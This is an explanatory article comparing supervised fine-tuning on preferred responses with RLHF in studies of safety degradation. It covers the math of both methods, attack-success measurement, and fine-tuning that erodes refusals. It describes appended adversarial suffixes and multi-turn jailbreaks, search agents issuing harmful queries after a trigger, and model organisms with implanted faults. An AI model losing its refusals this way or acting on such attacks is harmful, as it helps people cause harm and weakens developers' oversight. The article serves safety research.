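# Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses as a substitute for RLHF in studies of safety degradation

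## What are SFT on preferred responses, RLHF and safety degradation?

Pretraining teaches a large language model to continue text. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. The best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on preferred responses is a much simpler way to use the same data. It trains the language model to imitate the response people preferred in each comparison.

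Further training can also damage behaviour that a developer wanted to keep, such as refusing to help with a crime. Researchers call this safety degradation. They often study it by running SFT on preferred responses instead of RLHF, mostly because SFT is cheaper, and then draw conclusions about RLHF. How far those conclusions hold depends first on what the two procedures do with the same data.

### One preference pair under SFT

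Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get onto a neighbour's wifi without permission. One response declines and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password, while another lists password-cracking tools. A labeller prefers the refusal. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up a preference pair. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a standard collection of about 170,000 dialogues that each end in such a pair.

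Call the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ (it won) and the rejected response $y_l$ (it lost). SFT on preferred responses minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so its logarithm is the sum of their log-probabilities. Training therefore makes each token of the refusal more likely, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss usually excludes the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to write responses rather than users' questions (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

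This loss does not include the list of cracking tools. The list's probability may fall, because probabilities sum to one and the refusal's has risen, but no term in the loss specifically lowers it.

SFT also discards the information that "preferred" is a relative judgement. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used a commercial toxicity detector to score the preferred and rejected responses in their Helpful and Harmless training data. On a scale from 0 to 1, 5.7% of the preferred responses scored above 0.5, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones, so the labels do carry a weak signal against toxicity. SFT on the preferred responses trains the model to imitate the toxic 5.7% along with the rest, and leaves out the rejected responses it would need to learn the difference.

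### The same pair under RLHF

RLHF uses the pair to fit a reward model $r_\phi$, typically a language model whose last layer now gives a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two such scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 2 means a probability of 88%. Fitting the reward model means making the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible:

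$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Reward model training uses both the preferred and the rejected response, but only the difference between their scores matters. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, so the reward model learns which of two responses people prefer, but not whether either is good. The preference data is also noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside the training group with 69.6% accuracy.

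Reinforcement learning comes next. It looks for the model that solves

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The subscript $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the responses are sampled from the model being trained. The refusal that the labeller preferred influences this model only through the reward model, and is never used as an example to copy.

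The second term holds the model back. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which reinforcement learning began, and the KL divergence measures how far the current model's distribution over responses has moved from it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. If the wifi question had only two possible responses, and the frozen model refused with probability 0.9 and the trained one with probability 0.6, the divergence would be $0.6\ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.1) \approx -0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31$ nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.23, so the direction of the comparison matters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for a divergence of 0.31 is 0.031 units of reward, so the change improves the training objective if the average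 reward rises by more than that. Real responses run to many tokens, and the divergence adds up over them. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues set targets of between 3 and 12 nats. The divergence measures only the size of a change, so the penalty also applies to a model that merely rewords its refusals.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave two general reasons for the penalty, which are to keep the model within the range where the reward model's scores are valid and to preserve variety in the output.

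Because text comes in discrete tokens, no gradient runs from the score back through a sampled response. The standard way round this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). A round of PPO goes as follows:

1. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty.
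3. A further learned network estimates what score to expect. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ expresses how much better or worse things went than that estimate.
4. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Then the model writes fresh responses and the round begins again.

For the update, PPO maximises an objective that *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives as

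$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability under the parameters that sampled it. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, an update gains nothing further from a good token once that token has become 20% more likely. The clipping limits each single step, while the KL penalty limits the distance over the whole run.

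In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy. On-policy data are responses produced by the model being trained, while off-policy data come from people or another model. PPO is on-policy. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as collecting data with the current policy at every iteration. SFT on a public preference dataset is off-policy because another model wrote the responses. The distinction depends on the source of the data, not on the loss. If a researcher sampled pairs of responses from the starting model, had people label them and trained on the preferred ones, the data would be on-policy at first and become less so as the model changed.

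Ziegler and colleagues compared collecting all the human labels before reinforcement learning with collecting them throughout. PPO sampled from the current model in both cases, so only the reward model's training data differed. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the model trained with ongoing collection 71% of the time, but for simple style tasks the timing made no difference.

### DPO, between the two

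Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pair directly, with neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. Its loss uses a log ratio, which records how much more likely the model has made a response than the frozen reference did:

$$h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Put $\beta h_\theta$ in place of each score in the reward-model loss, and the result is the DPO loss:

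$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$ Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, so on paper DPO aims at the same target as RLHF.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss on the wifi pair is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The gradient then makes the refusal more likely and the cracking-tools response less likely, with a stronger effect on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO shares its fixed responses with SFT, and shares the contrast and the reference model with RLHF. Because only the difference between the two log ratios matters, the DPO loss can fall even while the refusal becomes less likely, provided that the log probability of the cracking-tools response falls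 further, whereas the SFT loss on a pair can fall only if the preferred response becomes more likely.

Li and colleagues count DPO as a variant of RLHF, as many papers do. For questions of safety, it seems better to use separate names, because DPO never scores text that the model generates during training.

### A stage of RLHF or a substitute for it

RLHF pipelines normally begin with SFT, which causes much of the confusion between the two. Lambert traces modern RLHF to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games from human comparisons. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models. They fitted a reward model to labellers' choices among four responses, then trained the language model against it using PPO with a KL penalty. InstructGPT then made three stages standard: SFT on about 13,000 prompts, reward model training on 33,000,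 and PPO on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

InstructGPT's SFT stage, however, trains the model to imitate demonstrations that labellers wrote, which nobody had compared with other responses. Li and colleagues, by contrast, describe the first step of RLHF as SFT on the preferred responses in the preference dataset.

*Direct Preference Optimization* uses supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses, which it calls Preferred-FT, both as a baseline and as a starting point for DPO. In the summarisation experiments, DPO, PPO and Preferred-FT all start from the same model, which had already been trained on human-written summaries. Preferred-FT hardly improves on that model, while a GPT-4 judge preferred DPO's output to the reference summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. For dialogue, no starting model was available, so Rafailov and colleagues made one with Preferred-FT and then trained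 it with DPO.

"The effect of SFT" can therefore mean its effect as one stage of RLHF or its effect as a substitute for the whole pipeline. Suppose a base model answers 60% of harmful requests, 30% after SFT on preferred responses, and 45% after PPO on top of that. The SFT stage cut the rate by 30 points, and PPO then reversed half of that cut. If SFT were used as a substitute for the whole pipeline, its result would overestimate the reduction from RLHF, which was only 15 points. Both effects are sensible to measure, but a study that tests only the base model and the SFT model has measured the effect of a stage, and it needs further argument to conclude anything about RLHF.

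"Reinforcement learning" can also refer to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer to a maths or coding problem without using human preferences. Modern recipes combine all of these methods. The open Tülu 3 recipe, as Lambert summarises it, uses about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. By 2026, leading models were going through many rounds of training. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compares the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning on safety, but it uses RLVR and does not test RLHF.

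### Measuring safety degradation

Safety degradation is a fall in some measured safety behaviour relative to the starting model, the checkpoint from which the training under study begins. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) formalises this for supervised training. It compares the loss $-\log\pi_\theta$ on each prompt's paired safe response with the starting model's loss, so that a prompt that was always difficult does not count as damage. The paper also proves that a limit on average degradation guarantees little. If fine-tuning adds 2 nats to the loss on 5% of prompts and nothing to the rest, average degradation is only 0.1 nats, but the model may no longer refuse the affected prompts.

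Most studies look at what the model writes. For harmful requests, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of requests, usually disguised, that a model answers. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) took requests from a public benchmark and used an attack that searches for a string of characters to append to the request to make compliance more likely. A classifier then judged each response. A small Qwen model answered 47.7% of the requests after SFT on the full Tülu 3 instruction data, and 37% after SFT on a version without the fifth of examples that most resembled unsafe training. The paper reports relative reductions of up to 22%, which here is a drop of about 11 percentage points.

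The success rate depends heavily on the attack. Reddy and colleagues also ran an attack that leads the model towards the harmful topic over several turns, and counted it as a success if any response along any path was unsafe. A low rate doesn't prove much by itself, since a model that refuses everything scores zero, so they also tested for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

Other behaviours need other tests, and Li and colleagues used several:

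- **Truthfulness:** the model picks the correct answer to each of the 817 questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark from four or five options.
- **Bias:** the model reads 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups, and the score is the share with which it agrees.
- **Privacy leakage:** the user tells the model a piece of personal information, asks it to keep this private, and then asks for it.

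Small choices in these tests can matter a lot. Ouyang and colleagues had people rate free-form answers to TruthfulQA and found InstructGPT generally more truthful than GPT-3. Li and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers and found that truthfulness fell over the course of the pipeline. The models and data also differed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but "RLHF improves truthfulness" is clearly too broad a claim to carry from one study to another. The bias score is also flawed, because a model that has become more agreeable in general will agree with more stereotypes. Li and colleagues suspect that this happened in their study.

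When a model can use tools, its actions may not match its reply. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) studied models trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine. Given a harmful request, they still mostly refused and searched for something harmless. But a small trigger that set off a search was enough to make them send a series of harmful queries, more than the instruction-tuned models they were trained from sent. A test that checks only the final reply would miss these queries.

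### Why the starting model matters

Suppose that training on some dataset leaves any model answering 30% of harmful requests. A study that started with a base model answering 80% would report an improvement in safety, while a study that started with a chat model answering 5% would report degradation, even though both used the same data and method and ended at the same rate.

Li and colleagues start from pretrained models, and Ouyang and colleagues compare InstructGPT with plain GPT-3. Such models have not been trained to refuse, so they have little refusal behaviour to lose, and any degradation has to show up in truthfulness, bias or privacy. Work on fine-tuning attacks starts from models that have already had safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes how later fine-tuning weakens models that their providers had made safe with RLHF or DPO. This can happen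 even when the training data looks harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), which treats the loss of safety as a kind of forgetting, reports higher attack success rates after fine-tuning LLaMA-2 and Mistral models on ordinary datasets of maths problems, sentiment labels and code.

In that second group of studies, researchers apply SFT to models that have already had safety training with RLHF or DPO, and the SFT degrades the effects of that training. A researcher who treats this SFT as a substitute for RLHF has to claim that another round of RLHF, from the same safe starting model and on the same preference pairs, would have degraded the same safety behaviour.

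## Why do safety researchers use the substitute, and what do they infer from it?

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a customer fine-tunes a finished chat model. They were not trying to replace RLHF. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had recently opened to customer fine-tuning, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which had been trained for safety with both SFT and RLHF. They trained each model for one pass over ordinary instruction datasets that were not designed to weaken refusals, then gave it 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. After training on the Alpaca dataset, the share of answers scoring 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1%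 for Llama. After training on the Dolly dataset, the shares were 23.9% and 12.1%, respectively.

Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations. The model may forget its safety training, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict. Mixing safety examples into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to around 20%, still far above its original level.

SFT was the right method for this question because it was the method available to customers. OpenAI's service accepted example conversations and let customers set only the number of training passes. The result therefore doesn't depend on any assumption about RLHF. Using it as evidence about RLHF requires two inferences, one from SFT to reinforcement learning and another from instruction data, where nobody compared responses, to preference data.

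By 2026 researchers had moved on to asking which examples degrade safety. Reddy and colleagues recount that a 2024 study by He and colleagues traced much of the degradation to a small subset of harmless-looking examples. Toxicity filters tend to miss these examples because their text isn't toxic. Reddy and colleagues therefore judged how closely each example resembled unsafe training by its gradient, the change it would make to the model's parameters. They computed gradients for all 939,343 examples in the Tülu 3 instruction data and filtered out a fifth of them, including failed tool calls, arithmetic word problems and plain coding tasks.

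Filtering does not always work so well. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a June 2026 research update from Google DeepMind, reports that removing undesirable examples from SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. It examines traits of Gemini such as negative emotion and confusion about the date, which are very different from refusal, so both results may be right.

### The practical reasons

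SFT needs only the model being trained, whereas PPO, according to *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), needs four networks at once, plus another to score harm in safety-oriented versions. When the paper compared its own SFT-based safety method with RLHF, it cut the preference dataset to 1% of its size to keep the RLHF run manageable. The SFT-based method had the lower attack success rate, but RLHF trained on so little data is a weak baseline. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) says more generally that SFT takes much less data and time.

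A 2026 research proposal on Manifund, a site where researchers seek funding, budgets 9,240 hours on Nvidia H200 chips for 168 runs of "full post-training" on a model of about 3 billion parameters. That comes to 55 hours and $165 a run. Its 16 fine-tuning attacks, including retesting, need 100 hours in total, or about $19 each. The proposed pipeline consists of SFT, DPO and RLVR, so these figures don't cover RLHF itself. Still, at this model size, cost seems more likely to be a barrier for a study with dozens of conditions than for one that adds a single reinforcement learning run as a check.

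PPO is also harder to run reliably. *SuperHF* (2023) proposed a "simpler and more robust" method that keeps the reward model but replaces PPO with a supervised loss, applied over repeated rounds of sampling and fine-tuning. Training took longer. SuperHF is much closer to RLHF than SFT on preferred responses is, because the model trains on its own sampled responses.

Researchers who study training data may choose SFT more for the control it gives them than for its lower cost. An SFT dataset is a fixed list, so a researcher can delete one example, train again and compare the results. PPO trains on responses that the model generates during the run, and these differ from run to run. Reddy and colleagues could rank their SFT examples before training began, which would not be possible with the responses in an RLHF run.

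Laboratories also mostly keep their preference data and reward models private, so outside researchers can at best imitate a commercial model's RLHF with public data. If they use SFT on a public dataset instead, other groups can at least repeat the training exactly.

### What the papers claim for themselves

Few papers say outright that they use SFT on preferred responses in place of RLHF. More often, a paper studies only SFT and leaves readers to extend the result. *Beyond Average Safety* mentions preference optimisation as one way developers adapt models, then confines its method to "the supervised setting". Papers that do name a substitute for RLHF tend to name a different one. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, uses DPO and calls it "a lightweight alternative to RLHF with competitive performance". Competitive performance is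 a reason to expect similar helpfulness, but not a direct reason to expect similar damage to safety.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested whether SFT and RLHF would reverse changes that researchers had made to models to suppress refusals or shorten answers. SFT largely brought refusals back, while RLHF with PPO left them suppressed. However, the two runs used different settings, and the RLHF prompts came from a different dataset than the SFT data, so the paper warns that differences in outcome "should not be interpreted as effects of the training methods".

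*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) most directly addresses whether conclusions from one setting carry over to another. Some researchers use SFT to train models to follow a safety specification, some to build "model organisms" (models with a deliberately implanted fault, for testing detection methods), and some to teach a small, easily measured habit in order to study learning itself. De la Fuente and Conmy took lessons from one of these groups and tested them in another.

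In safety training, models generalise better when the training text includes the reason for a behaviour. In a small test, a model learned to put its final answers to maths questions in a box. Trained on examples alone, it boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other kinds of question. When each training response also stated the policy of always boxing the answer, it boxed 94.5%.

Researchers working with model organisms have also learned that training on another model's text can damage capabilities. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Claude-written responses to follow a philosophical specification. After this training, its accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, had fallen. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated prompts recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the intended behaviour, but answers to the same prompts from another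 Claude model did not help.

Further SFT on harmless data after the safety training restored the GPQA score but weakened the behaviour that the safety training had instilled. At the worst point, the model with safety SFT alone had lost 88% of the original effect, while a version first trained on documents about the specification had lost 39%. Each result comes from a single run, and de la Fuente and Conmy treat the results as evidence of the direction of the effect rather than precise estimates.

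All three lessons held up, which is encouraging for moving findings between research areas, but the training method stayed the same throughout. De la Fuente and Conmy say that their claims concern "supervised fine-tuning, not post-training as a whole", and that capability failures and the value of the remedy could differ under reinforcement learning. Their second experiment gives a reason to expect this, because the damage depended on training with another model's text, whereas PPO trains on the model's own.

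### Three ways to justify the step to RLHF

The simplest justification is that both methods use the same human preferences, so both should change behaviour in the same direction. This requires the reward model to score the preferred response above what the starting model would have written, which preference data does not guarantee. Suppose both responses to a request for wifi-cracking tools comply, and the labeller picks the clearer one. SFT on that response trains a refusing model to comply. Under RLHF, the same model would mostly sample refusals, and the outcome would depend on whether the reward model scores a refusal above or below an occasional compliant answer. The pair contains no refusal, so it does not determine which would score higher.

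Old data widens the gap between SFT on preferred responses and RLHF. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, scored the Helpful and Harmless dataset with a current reward model. The preferred responses scored higher on average than the rejected ones, but both groups had negative scores. The recipe therefore uses only the dataset's prompts. The model writes its own responses, and the reward model scores those. A negative score means little by itself, but if a recent chat model already writes higher-scoring responses, SFT on the preferred ones would lower its reward, while RLHF would raise it.

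Another justification treats SFT as a worst case. SFT forces the model to imitate whatever is in the data, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF holds the model near its starting point, so a safety behaviour that survives SFT should also survive RLHF. This assumes that RLHF never does more damage than SFT, for the behaviour in question and a comparable amount of training. *Bait* (2026) gives reason to doubt that, citing several studies in which reinforcement learning on a deliberately harmful reward did more damage than harmful SFT. Even if the assumption held, it would support only reassuring conclusions. A behaviour that degrades under SFT might still survive RLHF, so the worst-case argument gives no grounds for predicting degradation under RLHF.

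A third defence is that SFT is part of the training pipeline anyway, so its effects occur in real models. This is true of SFT as a stage, but it supports conclusions about the finished model only if later stages leave those effects in place. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) offers the best evidence that they do. The team applied only the SFT stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and found the results remarkably similar to the production models across its safety evaluations. The team had expected otherwise, and cautions against extending the finding to other model families or future Geminis.

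Developers of other models have relied more on RLHF. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered a few thousand safe demonstrations for SFT and then switched entirely to RLHF to teach more nuanced responses. Adding adversarial prompts to the RLHF stage reduced the number of very low safety scores, although those scores came from Meta's own reward model. Results after SFT can also be a poor guide to results after reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) varied the SFT settings and found that the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score, although these scores measured performance rather than safety. Where the SFT stage uses demonstrations, as InstructGPT's did, the defence applies to SFT in general but not to SFT on preferred responses.

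### Five conclusions, from modest to demanding

How much the substitution matters depends on what a study concludes. Suppose a chat model answers 5% of harmful requests. After SFT on some preference dataset, it answers 15% with defence A and 25% with defence B. Researchers might draw any of five conclusions about RLHF from these numbers, and each requires SFT and RLHF to agree in a different way.

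The most modest inference is that safety degradation *can happen* under RLHF. A single RLHF run that ends above 5% would confirm this, and no run that stays below 5% can refute it. Qi and colleagues showed that degradation can happen under SFT, and there is some evidence beyond SFT. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that training an SFT model on preference pairs slightly lowered its average safety on six benchmarks. The paper suggests that the prompts may be responsible, since strong and weak preference data had the same effect. Li and colleagues' finding that truthfulness fell over an RLHF pipeline is also consistent with degradation beyond SFT. For this inference, SFT experiments are useful mainly for suggesting where to look for degradation under RLHF.

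To conclude that a given kind of training reduces safety, a researcher needs SFT and RLHF to change safety in the same direction, from the same starting model and for the same behaviour. If RLHF lowered the model's rate of harmful responses from 5% to 3%, the SFT result would mislead. Researchers can't assume the direction, because although most studies find that later training weakens safety, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* found that safety gains in tool-using agents persisted through later helpfulness training. That study used DPO, tested agents and defined safety more broadly than refusal, and any of these could explain the difference.

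Much recent work aims to rank methods by how well they resist safety degradation. *Beyond Average Safety* compares its method with seven earlier defences, all under SFT on data containing many harmful examples. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares the timing of safety data in pretraining, and retests each model after one pass of SFT on school maths problems. Such a ranking carries over to RLHF if the order stays the same, even if RLHF does much less damage than SFT. The order could reverse if the higher-ranked method works by blocking something specific to SFT, such as imitation of unfamiliar text. A study that stops at SFT may also miss a difference that shows up after further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) finished pretraining one copy of a small model on web text and another on safety text, then gave both identical SFT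 and DPO. After DPO, the copy trained on safety text refused 69.1% of the time and the other 59.0%.

A claim about *how large* the degradation is holds for RLHF only if RLHF also ends near 15% and 25%. Reddy and colleagues report a relative reduction of up to 22% in attack success, but there is little reason to expect the same figure under RLHF. Even two SFT runs on the same data can give different results. When Qi and colleagues retrained on Alpaca with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, harmfulness generally rose further. Comparing sizes across methods therefore requires a common measure of how much training each model has had. Steps and epochs do not provide one, because a step of PPO is not equivalent to a step of SFT.

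Claims about *mechanism* demand the most, because identical attack success rates could still have different causes. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* proposes that ordinary fine-tuning makes a model's parameters drift, step by step, in a dangerous direction. To define that direction, its authors ran SFT on harmful responses and recorded the resulting change in the parameters, $V_{\mathrm{danger}}$. They then trained a Qwen model on 5,000 Dolly examples and measured how far it had moved along that direction at each step $t$:

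$$p(t) = \Big\langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\; \frac{V_{\mathrm{danger}}}{\lVert V_{\mathrm{danger}}\rVert} \Big\rangle$$

As $p$ rose from 0 to about 6, a safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1, as if the model had left a region where changes had a limited effect on safety. Movement along a matching safety direction, which the authors obtained with DPO, stayed near zero throughout.

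This account applies to RLHF only if reinforcement learning moves the parameters along the same direction, with a similar point of collapse. The experiment doesn't test this. SFT also produced both the danger direction and the drift, so some of the overlap may reflect what SFT runs have in common rather than danger itself. In a related study, *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues built a suite of models with implanted behaviours to test a suspicion that SFT makes such behaviours unrealistically easy to find inside a model. They report that the results of interpretability methods depend strongly on how the model was trained.

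Mechanisms can be hard to identify even when SFT is the only method used. In de la Fuente and Conmy's boxing experiment, stating the reason for the habit seemed to explain why it spread beyond maths, but they cannot explain why the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers when they replaced the reason with a neutral sentence that never mentioned boxes.

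## How far does each method move a model, in theory?

Researchers can calculate some differences between SFT on preferred responses and RLHF from the training objectives, without training a model. The calculation rests on three assumptions: the language model fits its objective perfectly, the reward model matches the labellers' preferences exactly, and training reaches the best possible value of its objective. No real run meets all three, but the results show what limits each method and what its outcome depends on. The formulas below are for a single prompt, so they omit $x$.

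### The optimum of RLHF

For a distribution $\pi$ over responses, the average reward and the KL penalty in the RLHF objective fit under one sum:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The last denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, gives

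$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this exact solution.

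RLHF therefore multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one response has a reward $\Delta$ higher than another, RLHF multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and values of $\beta$ from two papers are comparable only if their reward models use the same scale. The examples below use the Bradley–Terry scale, on which the gap between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that labellers prefer one response to the other.

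A response that the starting model could never produce keeps a probability of zero. For every other response, there is no fixed limit on how much its probability can be multiplied. As $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum concentrates on whichever of these responses have the highest reward, however unlikely they were under the starting model.

### What SFT on preferred responses fits

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen preference pair has $y$ as its preferred response. The average SFT loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$ plus the entropy of $p$, which training cannot change. The loss is lowest when $\pi = p$, so a perfectly fitted model reproduces the distribution of preferred responses.

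What that distribution looks like depends on who wrote the pairs. Let $\mu$ be the model that wrote them, drawing the two responses independently. A response becomes the preferred one if it comes first and wins, or comes second and wins, so

$$p(y) = 2\,\mu(y)\,w(y), \qquad w(y) = \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

Here $w(y)$ is the response's average chance of beating another response from the same model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this to a person who picks one of $K$ candidates, as users of image generators often do. Each candidate's probability is then multiplied by a factor between 0 and $K$.

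When the starting model wrote the pairs, $\mu = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and SFT multiplies the probability of each response by twice its average chance of winning. That factor is at most 2, which also limits the divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y p(y)\log\big(2w(y)\big) \le \log 2 \approx 0.69 \text{ nats}$$

The true divergence is smaller still, because the responses cannot all win every comparison. With noiseless labels, the preferred response is simply the better of two samples, which is best-of-$n$ sampling with $n = 2$. The standard formula for the divergence of best-of-$n$ from the model that supplied the samples is

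$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 2$, this gives about 0.19 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound on the actual divergence, which is lower when, for example, only a few distinct responses are possible. Noisy labels cannot raise the divergence above 0.19 nats.

For safety research, a direct bound on the rate of a behaviour is more useful. If the starting model complies with a harmful request with probability $a$, a compliant response can be preferred only when at least one of the two samples complies, which has probability $1-(1-a)^2 = 2a - a^2$. A model that complies 10% of the time can therefore reach at most 19%, even if labellers always prefer compliance. It cannot fall below 1%, because both samples comply in 1% of pairs, so the preferred response must comply too.

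RLHF has no such limit. By the formula above, best-of-$n$ would need at least 54 candidates per prompt to reach even 3 nats, the lowest of Rafailov and colleagues' KL targets. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning on samples from older versions of a model, describes the same restriction as a result of the training algorithm. Training on only positive examples encourages the model to stay close to the distribution that produced them, so it can make only limited progress before it needs new samples.

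The two formulas also depend on different models. The RLHF optimum depends on the starting model and the reward, but not on the source of the pairs. The SFT optimum depends on the source of the pairs and how labellers judged them, so the starting model affects it only if that model generated the pairs.

### One harmful request

Suppose a starting model complies with a certain harmful request 10% of the time and refuses otherwise. When one response complies and the other refuses, labellers prefer the compliant one 80% of the time. They have no preference between two compliant responses or between two refusals. Odds of 80 to 20 correspond to a reward gap of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

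If the starting model writes the pairs, both responses comply in 1% of them and only one complies in 18%. The compliant response is preferred in four fifths of that 18%, so compliant responses make up $0.01 + 0.8 \times 0.18 = 15.4\%$ of the preferred ones. SFT then produces a model that complies 15.4% of the time.

RLHF multiplies the starting odds of compliance, 1 to 9, by $4^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ the odds become 4 to 9, a 30.8% chance of compliance. With $\beta = 0.5$ they become 16 to 9, or a 64% chance. With $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is about a million, and the model almost always complies.

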